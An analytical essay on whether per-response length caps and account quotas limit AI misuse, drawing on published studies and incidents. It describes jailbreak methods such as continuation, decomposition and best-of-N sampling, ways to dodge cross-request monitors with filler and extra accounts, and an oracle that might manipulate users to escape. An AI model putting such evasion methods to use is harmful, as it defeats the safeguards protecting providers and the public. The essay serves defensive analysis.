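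Thirty tokens can hold at most about 500 bits. Ordinary English holds far less, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. A ten-digit number takes 33 bits, so 30 tokens could in principle hold 15 such numbers. A random password of 16 keyboard characters takes about 105 bits.

A developer who wants to limit an answer to a few bits has to restrict which answers the model can choose. Shortening the answer isn't enough, because a single freely chosen token can carry 16.6 bits, while a choice among 1,000 help articles carries about 10.

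The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure its harm. "Yes" can be very dangerous if the question is whether a nearly finished weapon will work, while a 2,000-word essay on roses is harmless. Counting bits is useful for working out whether a developer can check every answer the model could give, and so know in advance how harmful the worst one is. This is feasible for eight possible answers but not for the 10^150 possible sequences of 30 tokens.

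### Low-bandwidth oracles

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a system built on this principle. An oracle is an AI system that its designers confine to answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke are concerned that a highly intelligent oracle that wants to escape might manipulate its users through its answers. This danger comes from the system, whereas most caps in use guard against the user.

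Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that the designers have judged safe. The smallest useful list is "yes" and "no". If the designers want more general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that. This is a per-response cap with an explicit safety argument. The weak point is the estimate, and Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that designers who are unsure of it may have to allow far fewer answers than they would like.

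One example is an oracle that picks the company whose shares will do best over the next week. If it chooses from 500 companies on a stock exchange, its answer carries about 9 bits. At the end of the week, the designers look at the share prices and reward the oracle according to how well its choice did.

An oracle's reward for an answer has to depend on that answer alone. An oracle that also maximized later rewards might give a series of answers that were safe individually but dangerous together. Using several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each, but the halves could combine into a dangerous message. This is safe only if the designers can verify each part by itself before asking for the next.

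Many questions don't suit such a system. It can't explain an idea, write a program or design a drug, because nobody can list the possible answers beforehand. It can choose among existing research proposals but not write a new one. It also does badly when giving an answer can make it true. If investors buy whatever share the oracle names, the oracle is determining the winner as much as predicting it. Some answers are also hard to grade. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest judging advice on which research project to fund by also funding a randomly chosen project for comparison.

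The same paper also describes an oracle whose answers can be any length. This oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system checks the answer against later events, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Even for this threat, then, limiting the amount of output is one option among others.

A fixed list of answers also works against malicious users, so it is useful even if one doubts that an oracle would try to escape. OpenAI, for example, advises answering support questions with existing help articles. But the system then no longer writes anything, and many applications use a generative model because they need new text.

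### Does a shorter message persuade less?

OpenAI originally worried about long misleading articles, and persuasion is a natural test of that worry. Shorter messages seem to persuade less than longer ones, but they still have most of the effect.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with AI models that tried to change their political opinions. For comparison, some people read a single 200-word message (about 270 tokens) written by a model. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, so one short message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

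Facts mattered more than rhetorical technique. Telling the models to provide information made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale instead of 8.3. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30-point shift in opinion. This is a correlation, but if the claims caused the persuasion, a cap that removed ten of them would reduce the shift by about 3 points. The cap might also remove some false claims, since the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

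A later experiment came closer to testing a cap. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against elite competitive debaters. The debaters averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per reply. The models averaged 294 words and began replying almost at once. The researchers then instructed the models to write about 51 words per reply and made them wait about as long as the debaters had.

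The restricted models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones. They tied with debaters the researchers had coached, whereas the unrestricted models beat those debaters by 4.1 points. Conversations with both kinds of model lasted between six and seven turns, so the restricted models wrote about a sixth as many words in total.

The coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, so the restricted models must have moved it by about the same amount. The restriction cut the number of words by more than 80% but the effect by only around 30%. In an earlier experiment in the series, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points, so a model that writes 51 words at a time is still about twice as persuasive as they were.

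The design also leaves open how much of the loss came from length, because Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, and a long wait may have reduced persuasion by itself. They also didn't truncate replies. The models knew the target length and wrote complete short messages, while a hard cap of about 70 tokens would have cut off a 294-word reply after its opening sentences. A truncated reply might persuade less than a complete short message, but the person running the campaign could avoid truncation by telling the model to be brief.

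### Limiting content instead of length

Developers can also restrict what an answer contains, and two approaches now have published measurements. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers stop an answer while the model is writing it. To build them, Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. They use a language model to generate many examples of each kind, then train the classifiers on those examples.

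One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another estimates, after every token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. The stopped answer looks truncated to the user, but a harmless answer can run to its full length.

In automated tests, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, preventing about 94% of those that would have worked. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, so at most 0.38% of ordinary conversations were lost. Dividing 94% by 0.38% gives a selectivity of roughly 250. The selectivity against determined people is presumably lower, because real attackers adapt and these tests used a fixed set of attacks. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

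An earlier, less selective version held up well against more than 3,000 hours of human attacks but would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

During those attacks, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. In fact, the software had been releasing up to 128 tokens, or about 96 words, after the classifier flagged the answer, so improving the classifier's judgement would not have helped.

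Cunningham and colleagues describe a successor that uses less compute. Attackers had beaten the earlier system by getting the model to disguise its answers, which a classifier given only the answer couldn't always decode. The new system evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It checks every exchange with a detector that needs very little compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made, then passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier.

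In a month-long trial on live traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. It needed 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, a method that got answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's on more than five of the eight target questions.

These systems may also miss harm in very short answers. Cunningham and colleagues train the low-compute detector to average its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token doesn't stop a harmless answer. A decisive fact of five tokens could reach the user before the average rises. However, the prompt will often reveal the danger first, and the larger classifier reads the prompt as well as the answer.

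*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI approach that changes the model itself. Training rewards each answer by its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The model learns to help as far as it safely can and leave out detail that someone could act on. For example, it may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no usable instructions.

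A short answer can be more dangerous than a long one. In one example comparing two OpenAI models, a user asks for the electrical specifications of a firing circuit for pyrotechnics and tells the model to be concise. The older model, o3, replies with a brief calculation and a small table of parts, which could help someone build a bomb. GPT-5, with the new training, withholds the figures and writes well over 100 words about standards, manufacturers' data and other ways it could help. A tight limit on output would have cut more from the safe answer than from the dangerous one.

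Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones, and its safe answers were also more helpful. On a separate set of biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The biology figures measure how severe the failures were, not how often they happened.

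GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides this training, so a fairer comparison used two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers from the model with the new training safe, against 87% for the one trained to refuse. They found the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, although its failures there were probably less severe. Legitimate experts also get less detail, so a licensed fireworks technician who needs the figures for the circuit has to get them from the manufacturer.

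## Can a user get round a cap by asking many times?

A user can usually get round a per-response cap by asking more than once, which takes little besides time. The cap applies to each answer separately, but the harm depends on everything the user collects. A quota slows the user down, and a provider that looks at all of a user's requests together can sometimes catch the attempt.

### The arithmetic

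Suppose a harmful text takes 6,000 tokens, about 4,500 words, and the provider caps each answer at 300 tokens. The user needs 20 requests, which take ten minutes at half a minute each.

Adding a quota of 3,000 tokens per account per day would limit the user to ten full answers a day, so the text would take two days, or one day with two accounts. The number of days is the length of the text divided by the daily quota and by the number of accounts. The per-response cap doesn't affect it. Lowering the cap to 100 tokens would triple the number of requests to 60, but the text would still take two days with one account.

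A lower cap makes the text more expensive, because the user's software resends the earlier part with every request. Over 20 requests, this adds up to 57,000 tokens of input for 6,000 tokens of output. Halving the cap would roughly double the input.

This arithmetic describes continuation, in which the user asks for the rest of an answer that the cap cut off. Continuation works only if the model does not refuse to write the text. If it does refuse, the user can divide the forbidden request into parts that each look harmless (decomposition) or resend the request, often with small variations, until one attempt succeeds (repeated sampling). Both methods are meant to get past refusals, so people would use them even if there were no caps.

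### Continuation: a novel in 480 pieces

The best measurement of continuation comes from copyright research. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial models would reproduce books memorised in training. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to carry on. If it did, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book's text, until the model refused or announced the end of the book, or until they reached a preset number of requests.

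To score the result, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. These are the figures for the first Harry Potter novel, which is about 80,000 words long:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
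| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |

Each row is a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table doesn't rank the models. Claude and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak before they would start, and the costs don't include it. The Grok 3 figures are puzzling because the researchers report a limit of 500 tokens per answer, and 52 answers of that length would hold only about 20,000 words.

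Claude's answers were at most 250 tokens, or under 190 words. A cap of that size therefore didn't prevent someone from collecting nearly the whole novel, but it did make doing so expensive. If every request included all the text collected so far, the 480 requests would have contained about 29 million tokens of input. At the same rate per token, the 6,000-token text in the earlier example would cost about 25 cents.

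The short answers even helped the researchers. With a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, Claude sometimes refused to continue, but with 250 tokens it didn't refuse in any later experiment. Ahmed and colleagues found they had to set a different limit for each model to avoid the output filters, perhaps because a short passage contains too little text for a filter to recognise. A provider that lowered its cap to 250 tokens might have weakened its other safeguards against copying.

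Refusals were a greater obstacle than length. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 recovered words. But it sometimes accepted a request it had refused a few minutes earlier, and the researchers recovered more text when they retried and started afresh at each chapter.

A famous novel is relatively easy to extract by asking the model to continue, since the model has memorised what comes next, but most of the experiments on the 13 books recovered no more than 10% of the text. A long technical procedure would be harder to collect if the model had to compose it, and providers presumably guard weapons information more carefully than novels. The experiment is strong evidence only that a per-response cap won't stop a user once the model complies with requests to continue.

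### Decomposition: questions that look harmless alone

A user can split a harmful task into requests that are each unobjectionable. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also want. A cap tight enough to make those responses useless would affect honest applicants too.

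*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with two small models. Each broke dangerous multiple-choice questions into six sub-questions, put them to a larger model protected by filters, and worked out the answer from the replies. The test used only 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions, all of which the filter would have blocked if asked directly. Both small models learned more this way than from a standard jailbreak, although for one of them the difference in chemistry could easily have been chance. The method also set off the filters less often. With one small model, an attack on a biology question set them off 0.34 times on average, compared with 1.15 times for the jailbreak.

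Brown and colleagues made the test more demanding by looking for questions that a weak model couldn't answer, that well-guarded models would refuse, and that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. Only 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates passed every check. The attacker used a weak model without safeguards to split each question and combine the answers, and could send a strong model at most 12 requests per question.

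Decomposition worked best on the models that were best at refusing. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly. The most successful jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decomposition raised the figure from 3% to 46%, about the same as the best jailbreak. Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, and jailbreaks worked better on it than decomposition did.

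These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. An attacker can guess at multiple-choice questions, and picking the right option is much easier than carrying out a project. The researchers also counted an answer as correct when three strong models agreed on it, so some "correct" answers may be wrong. On questions that the strong model did not refuse, splitting the question into parts gave worse results than asking it directly. Splitting a task is also harder when each step changes an environment that later steps depend on.

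Still, 12 requests are very few. With a cap of 300 tokens and a quota of 3,000 tokens a day, a user could make them all within two days.

### Repeated sampling: trying until it works

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so a request it refuses once may succeed later. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that exploits this by sending many random variations of a request and keeping any answer that gets past the safeguards. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 0.5%, this chance is 39% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 1,000.

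The average success rate across many different requests rises more slowly with repeated attempts, because some requests are much harder than others. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fits the attack success rate (ASR) with a power law, −log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* depend on the model. With invented values of 5 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, the success rate would be 45% after 100 attempts, 73% after 1,000 and 88% after 10,000. Cutting a user's allowance from 1,000 attempts to 100 would then prevent only about 38% of the successes.

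Papers disagree on exactly how the success rate rises with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that the attempts in the original data weren't fully independent, because the researchers drew them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success doesn't follow a clean power law. A provider therefore can't use the published formula to determine a safe number of attempts.

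A per-response cap does almost nothing to stop repeated sampling, because most failed attempts are short refusals. A quota can do more, especially if it counts requests rather than tokens. Ahmed and colleagues used repeated sampling on two models that usually refused to reproduce the Harry Potter novel, and needed 258 attempts to get Claude to start and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. At ten requests a day, that would take 26 days for Claude and nearly a year and a half for GPT-4.1. With a quota of 3,000 tokens a day and 30 tokens per refusal, a user could make 100 attempts a day, so the same attempts would take three days for Claude and 52 for GPT-4.1.

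### Judging all the answers together

Glukhov and colleagues also offer a theory of why checking answers one at a time fails. They distinguish a "security adversary", who wants the model to produce a forbidden output, from an "inferential adversary", who wants to know something dangerous and may learn it from answers that are each permissible. A provider can tell whether a security adversary has succeeded by looking at the output. With an inferential adversary, the provider has to judge safety by how much the person has learned from all the answers together.

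Their measure defines leakage as *p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀), where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the adversary's confidence in the correct dangerous answer before and after the conversation. Multiplying by *p*₁ gives more weight to knowledge that someone could act on. Increases from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts as 100 times as much leakage.

If a safeguard guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε on average, Glukhov and colleagues prove that *k* answers together leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for the dependence between the answers. The safeguard has to treat each answer separately because the user can ask every question in a new conversation. If the dependence term is zero, a provider that wants to limit total leakage to 1 bit over 100 answers can allow only 0.01 bits per answer.

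The extra term covers information that appears only when someone puts the answers together. For example, one answer could be an encrypted message and another the key. Each alone reveals nothing about the message, so ε could be zero, but together they reveal all of it. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn of the same problem with two oracles that each give half an answer.

A per-response cap gives a very weak guarantee of this kind. By the calculation that gave 500 bits for 30 tokens, a 300-token answer could carry about 5,000 bits, far more than anyone needs to answer a dangerous question. A quota limits *k*, the number of answers, which reduces the *k*ε part of the bound in proportion, but *k* has to include every answer the person gets from every account.

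Lowering the leakage limit, ε, makes the model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a simple safeguard that gives the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns nothing. To meet the limit, *t* has to be ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing possible answer. If that answer would leak 1 bit and the limit is 0.01 bits, *t* is 1%. On the topics where the safeguard applies, honest users then get an answer to one question in a hundred, which makes the model 1% as useful as before.

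Other safeguards could do better, but the researchers derive a limit for them too. An honest user can learn no more than the sum of ε, whatever they want to know that the dangerous answer wouldn't settle, and whatever the reply reveals about permissible conclusions. A gardener asking about roses loses little, but a virologist may lose a lot because much of what she needs is also what an attacker needs.

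### How many queries an attack needs

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn the question round and ask how many queries an attacker needs if each one leaks a given amount. Their formula for the minimum is:

*N* = log₂(1/error) / *I*

Here the error is the chance of failure the attacker will accept, and *I* is the number of bits each query leaks about the attacker's target. For an error of 1%, log₂(100) is about 6.64, so the attacker needs at least 665 queries if each leaks 0.01 bits, and at least 67 if each leaks 0.1 bits. Reducing the error to 0.1% raises the minimum at 0.01 bits per query from 665 to 997. The number of queries needed therefore depends much more on the leak per query than on how certain the attacker wants to be.

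The formula can't be exactly right in every case. Suppose an attacker asks a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and the model answers correctly. That answer leaks one bit and leaves no error, but the formula would require seven queries to get the error down to 1%. The claim that the number of queries needed falls in proportion as leakage rises is more useful than the exact minimum.

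Kaneko and Baldwin tested this claim on seven models with three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, extracting a developer's hidden instructions, and recovering text that researchers had tried to make a model forget. When attackers adjusted each query based on earlier replies, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries they needed. When they reworded their requests without using the replies, they needed far more queries and the relationship disappeared.

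Attacks took far fewer queries when the provider revealed more than the answer. They took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when the attacker could also see the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, and a few dozen when the attacker could see the model's reasoning. For jailbreaks, however, success meant only that a safety classifier flagged the reply as harmful, so the figures don't measure how quickly an attacker would get something useful.

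These results also show why a cap on tokens does not necessarily reduce the number of bits leaked. Token probabilities leak information without adding tokens to the answer, so a 300-token cap doesn't reduce that leak. Visible reasoning does add tokens, and a cap might cut some of it off, but the provider can hide the reasoning without shortening the answer. The attacker can also choose questions so that even a one-word reply leaks a full bit about the target. To reduce leakage, a provider would do better to hide token probabilities and reasoning than to shorten answers, though some honest developers use both the probabilities and the reasoning.

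### Looking across requests

If the danger comes from the answers combined, the natural defence is to examine a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues tested this defence against decomposition. They scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

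Checking each request individually worked poorly. A standard safety classifier, Llama Guard, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of a question that had been split up. Further training on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Splitting a question into more parts also made each part look more harmless.

The simplest way to check a user's requests together is to read the most recent ones, up to about a hundred. This worked when about half of an attacker's requests served the attack, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the suspicious ones out of that range. Brown and colleagues therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and had a classifier judge them as a group. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the specially trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B,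 a larger general model.

A detector with an AUC of 0.86 is good enough to help a human investigator but not to ban people automatically. It might catch 80% of attackers while flagging 25% of honest users, a selectivity of about 3. If 100 users in a million were attackers, it would catch 80 of them and flag about 250,000 honest users. Real traffic may be easier to sort, since the harmless requests in the test were also about sensitive biology and cybersecurity. But harmless filler raised false alarms considerably, even with the improved method.

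Filler slows the attacker down when there is also a quota. Suppose the quota is ten requests a day, an attack needs 12, and the attacker hides each one among nine harmless requests. The attack then takes 120 requests, which is 12 days instead of two. A quota and a monitor can therefore achieve more together than either does alone.

A per-response cap may also help the monitor detect continuation, where a user openly asks for more of the same text 20 times. The cap forces the user to send more requests, which leaves more evidence. It is much less likely to help with decomposition, because the answers are often short enough to fit under the cap already.

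All of this assumes that the provider can tell which requests come from the same person. A user can split the requests among several accounts, so that each account shows only part of the pattern, or between two companies' models, so that neither company has the full set.

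## Do quotas on accounts limit harm that comes from volume?

A quota on each account limits harm that comes from volume only if the people responsible can't easily get more accounts. Anyone who can open another account for a few dollars gets another quota with it. Where accounts are hard to get, quotas can limit spam, coordinated propaganda, mass-produced abusive images and copying a model by training another on its answers, because all of these take many outputs. They also apply to the short messages that OpenAI came to see as possibly the greater risk.

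### What a quota adds to the cost of each item

The most a person can generate is the number of accounts, times the quota, times the life of each account. If the quota is *q* items a day and the provider closes an account after *T* days, one account yields *q* × *T* items. If the account costs *a* dollars to open, it adds this much to the cost of each item:

*a* / (*q* × *T*)

Suppose a spammer pays $5 per account, the quota is 200 messages a day, and each account lasts ten days. Each account then yields 2,000 messages, which adds a quarter of a cent to the cost of each message. If the spammer earns a tenth of a cent per message by promoting dubious pills, the quota makes the business unprofitable. A fraudster who earns 5 cents per message loses only 5% of the revenue to account costs and carries on.

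The quota has very little effect if the provider never closes the accounts. Over a year, the same $5 account would produce 73,000 messages at less than a hundredth of a cent each.

The effect of a quota also depends on why accounts close. Suppose the provider's software has a one in 1,000 chance of catching each bad message. An account yields about 1,000 messages on average, whether the spammer sends them in an hour or a month, so the quota slows the spammer down without making each message more expensive. If closure instead takes a fixed time, perhaps because an investigator needs three days to reach a complaint, the quota limits how many messages the account can send before it closes. In three days, an account could send 600 messages under a quota of 200 a day, but 60,000 under a quota of 20,000 a day.

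### Propaganda and open-weight models

For propaganda, the cost of accounts matters relative to what a campaign already spends on writing. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations to estimate the cost of writing short social media posts. Workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, and the estimated average cost was 44 cents per post.

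Musser assumed that a campaign using a language model would still pay someone to review each post, which would be 2 to 10 times as fast as writing one. On average, using the model saves money once more than a quarter of its posts are usable. If three-quarters are usable, the averages of his ranges give a cost of about 13 cents per usable post, and a campaign of 10 million posts saves about $3 million. Using data Twitter released about accounts it had removed, Musser estimated that operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021.

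Musser analysed bans rather than quotas, but he noted that his model could also handle limits on volume. He assumed that getting round a ban takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. The table uses that as the price of an account and assumes that each account lasts ten days, the campaign always uses its full quota, and three-quarters of the posts are usable:

| Quota, in posts per day | Account cost per usable post | Total cost per usable post |
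|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 cents | 14 cents |
| 100 | 0.9 cents | 14 cents |
| 10 | 9 cents | 23 cents |
| 3 | 30 cents | 44 cents |

The quota would have to fall to about three posts a day before hiring writers would work as well for the campaign. Few honest customers would accept a limit that low. Musser's result for bans is similar. To deter the campaign completely, the provider would need about a 4% chance of detecting misuse in each output (95% range: 0.9% to 12%), or about one ban every 25 outputs.

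This argument leaves out open-weight models by assuming that the only alternative to a hosted model is writing by hand. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on their own computers, where no provider can count the output or close the account. A propagandist can switch to one once the burden of the controls on a hosted model outweighs its advantage in quality.

The availability of open-weight models limits what any quota can achieve. Musser found that without an open-weight alternative, ideal monitoring could add between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million to the cost of 10 million posts, depending on how reliable the hosted model was. With an open model 90% as reliable as the hosted one, the added cost fell to under $250,000. Elsewhere he gives $740,000 for a smaller gap, with 75% of the hosted model's posts usable and 70% of the open model's. This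 looks too high, because putting his average values into his formula gives about $100,000.

Small campaigns have less reason to switch from a hosted model to an open one, because an open model takes some work to set up. In one of Musser's examples, a propagandist spends $600 fine-tuning an open model to perform as well as a hosted one, where each output has a 0.1% chance of being caught. The open model is cheaper only for campaigns of more than about 130,000 outputs. Controls on hosted models therefore affect small operators most, while the large campaigns that produce most of the volume can avoid them.

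The gap between open and hosted models has probably almost closed for this purpose since 2023, because a 40-token post is easy for a modern model to write. If 99% of a hosted model's posts and 97% of an open model's were usable, and Musser's other averages were unchanged, controls could add at most about $21,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. Better models also need less human review, which makes accounts a larger share of the cost of a campaign on a hosted model but also makes the open model cheaper to use.

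Propagandists don't always choose the cheapest tool. Musser cites networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's stock refusals, probably because their operators had tried to generate posts with it and hadn't checked the results. He suggests that such operators may prefer whatever is easiest to adopt, even if it costs more. A quota on a hosted model could therefore restrain some propagandists even when another model would be cheaper for them.

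Musser points out that running a large network of fake social media accounts often costs more than producing the posts. A limit on posting set by the social media platform would apply whichever model wrote the text, so it may be more useful against propaganda than a limit on generation.

### DALL-E 2's image limits

When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it limited both the number of users and the number of images each could make. The limit on users was explicitly a safety measure. OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list while it improved its safety system, and hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*).

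Those early users had made more than 3 million images by May. OpenAI's system flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, that would be about 450 confirmed violations. However, OpenAI had described these users as trusted, and the count depends on what the system could detect.

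OpenAI also had a limit of 50 images a day, which it dropped when it began to charge for use. *DALL·E now available in beta* (OpenAI, 2022) says that users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit bought four images from a written prompt, so paid images cost about 3 cents each. The announcement lists filters, a ban on uploading realistic faces, and monitoring among its safety measures, but not the credits.

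*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes limiting each user's output as a popular way to prevent attacks and harmful generations, and gives DALL-E 2 as an example. There is some evidence that OpenAI's measures, taken together, worked. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone succeeded in using DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people without their consent.

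The quota probably contributed little. OpenAI had also removed sexual material from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, and suspended suspicious accounts. Few users would have reached the old daily limit. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that over 1.5 million users were making more than 2 million images a day, or about 1.3 each.

OpenAI later let developers build DALL-E 2 into their own programs. The Decoder reported a limit of 25 images every five minutes, which OpenAI said would let all users comfortably develop prototypes. At that rate, a developer could make 7,200 images a day, 144 times the old limit of 50. This suggests that OpenAI did not consider the old limit an important protection.

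### Grok's restriction to paying users

The Grok case involved far more abuse, and it began while a quota was in place. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can edit photos that people post on his social network, X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress the women and children in those photos or put them in bikinis.

Several groups estimated the volume:

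- According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, checked a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI. The Decoder reports that 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children, which suggests about 3 million in total. About 23,000 of these probably showed children.
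- The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things, but all of them are enormous.

X had offered the feature for free "with daily limits", according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The limits didn't prevent the flood of images, probably because so many people took part. The Times's total comes to about 490,000 images a day. If the daily limit had been ten images per user, 49,000 people could have made them all without opening any extra accounts. The cost model above describes one abuser who has to pay for many accounts, whereas each person in a crowd already has one.

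On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation by Grok on X to paying subscribers, which amounts to a quota of zero for everyone else. But Bloomberg found that the separate Grok app still made images for people without a subscription. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who call the restriction "insulting" and "not effective".

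It's hard to tell how much the restriction reduced the volume. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's sample covers 29 December to 9 January, so it ends on the day of the change. No comparable count for the following days seems to be public. Even with one, a fall after 14 January could be due to either of two measures, because X changed the rules again that day. According to a summary quoted by TechSpot (2026), the new rules blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. Engadget adds that the separate app could reportedly still be used to undress people in images.

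The paywall probably reduced the volume on X, since most people who use a free feature won't pay for it. But it would have been as likely to stop someone restoring an old family photo as someone editing a classmate's photo to undress them, so its selectivity would be around 1. If the people making abusive images were keener to continue and so more willing to pay, its selectivity would be lower. The block on revealing edits was presumably much more selective. It also suits the harm better, because a single image can humiliate the person in it.

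### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can use it to copy abilities it hasn't developed itself. Distillation takes many answers, so in principle a quota should be a good defence.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of carrying out such attacks on Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation, and Anthropic is a competitor with a commercial interest in the matter. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records such as network addresses, in some cases with support from other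 firms.

The totals average about 667 exchanges per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so the daily rate is unknown, but an account active for a month would have averaged 22 exchanges a day. An ordinary quota wouldn't have stopped that. At the 20 requests per minute allowed in OpenAI's example, one account could send all 667 in 34 minutes.

Some accounts may have been much busier than the average. Moonshot's are the likeliest examples, because it made 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic describes as hundreds of accounts. With 500 accounts, that would be 6,800 exchanges each. Even if there were only 100 accounts and they made all the exchanges in a month, each would have averaged about 1,100 a day, or less than one a minute. The accounts may also have carried other traffic, since Anthropic found proxy services (companies that resell access to Claude) mixing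 distillation with unrelated customers' requests. And the exchanges may have been long, so a token quota could have been reached sooner than a request quota.

To halve the copying over a month with the same accounts, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 11 exchanges a day. A programmer working with Claude can use that many in a morning. The companies could also have responded by doubling the number of accounts. At Musser's price of $6.84 each, the original 24,000 accounts would have cost about $164,000, or one cent per exchange. Real prices may be quite different, but $164,000 would be a small expense for a company training advanced AI models.

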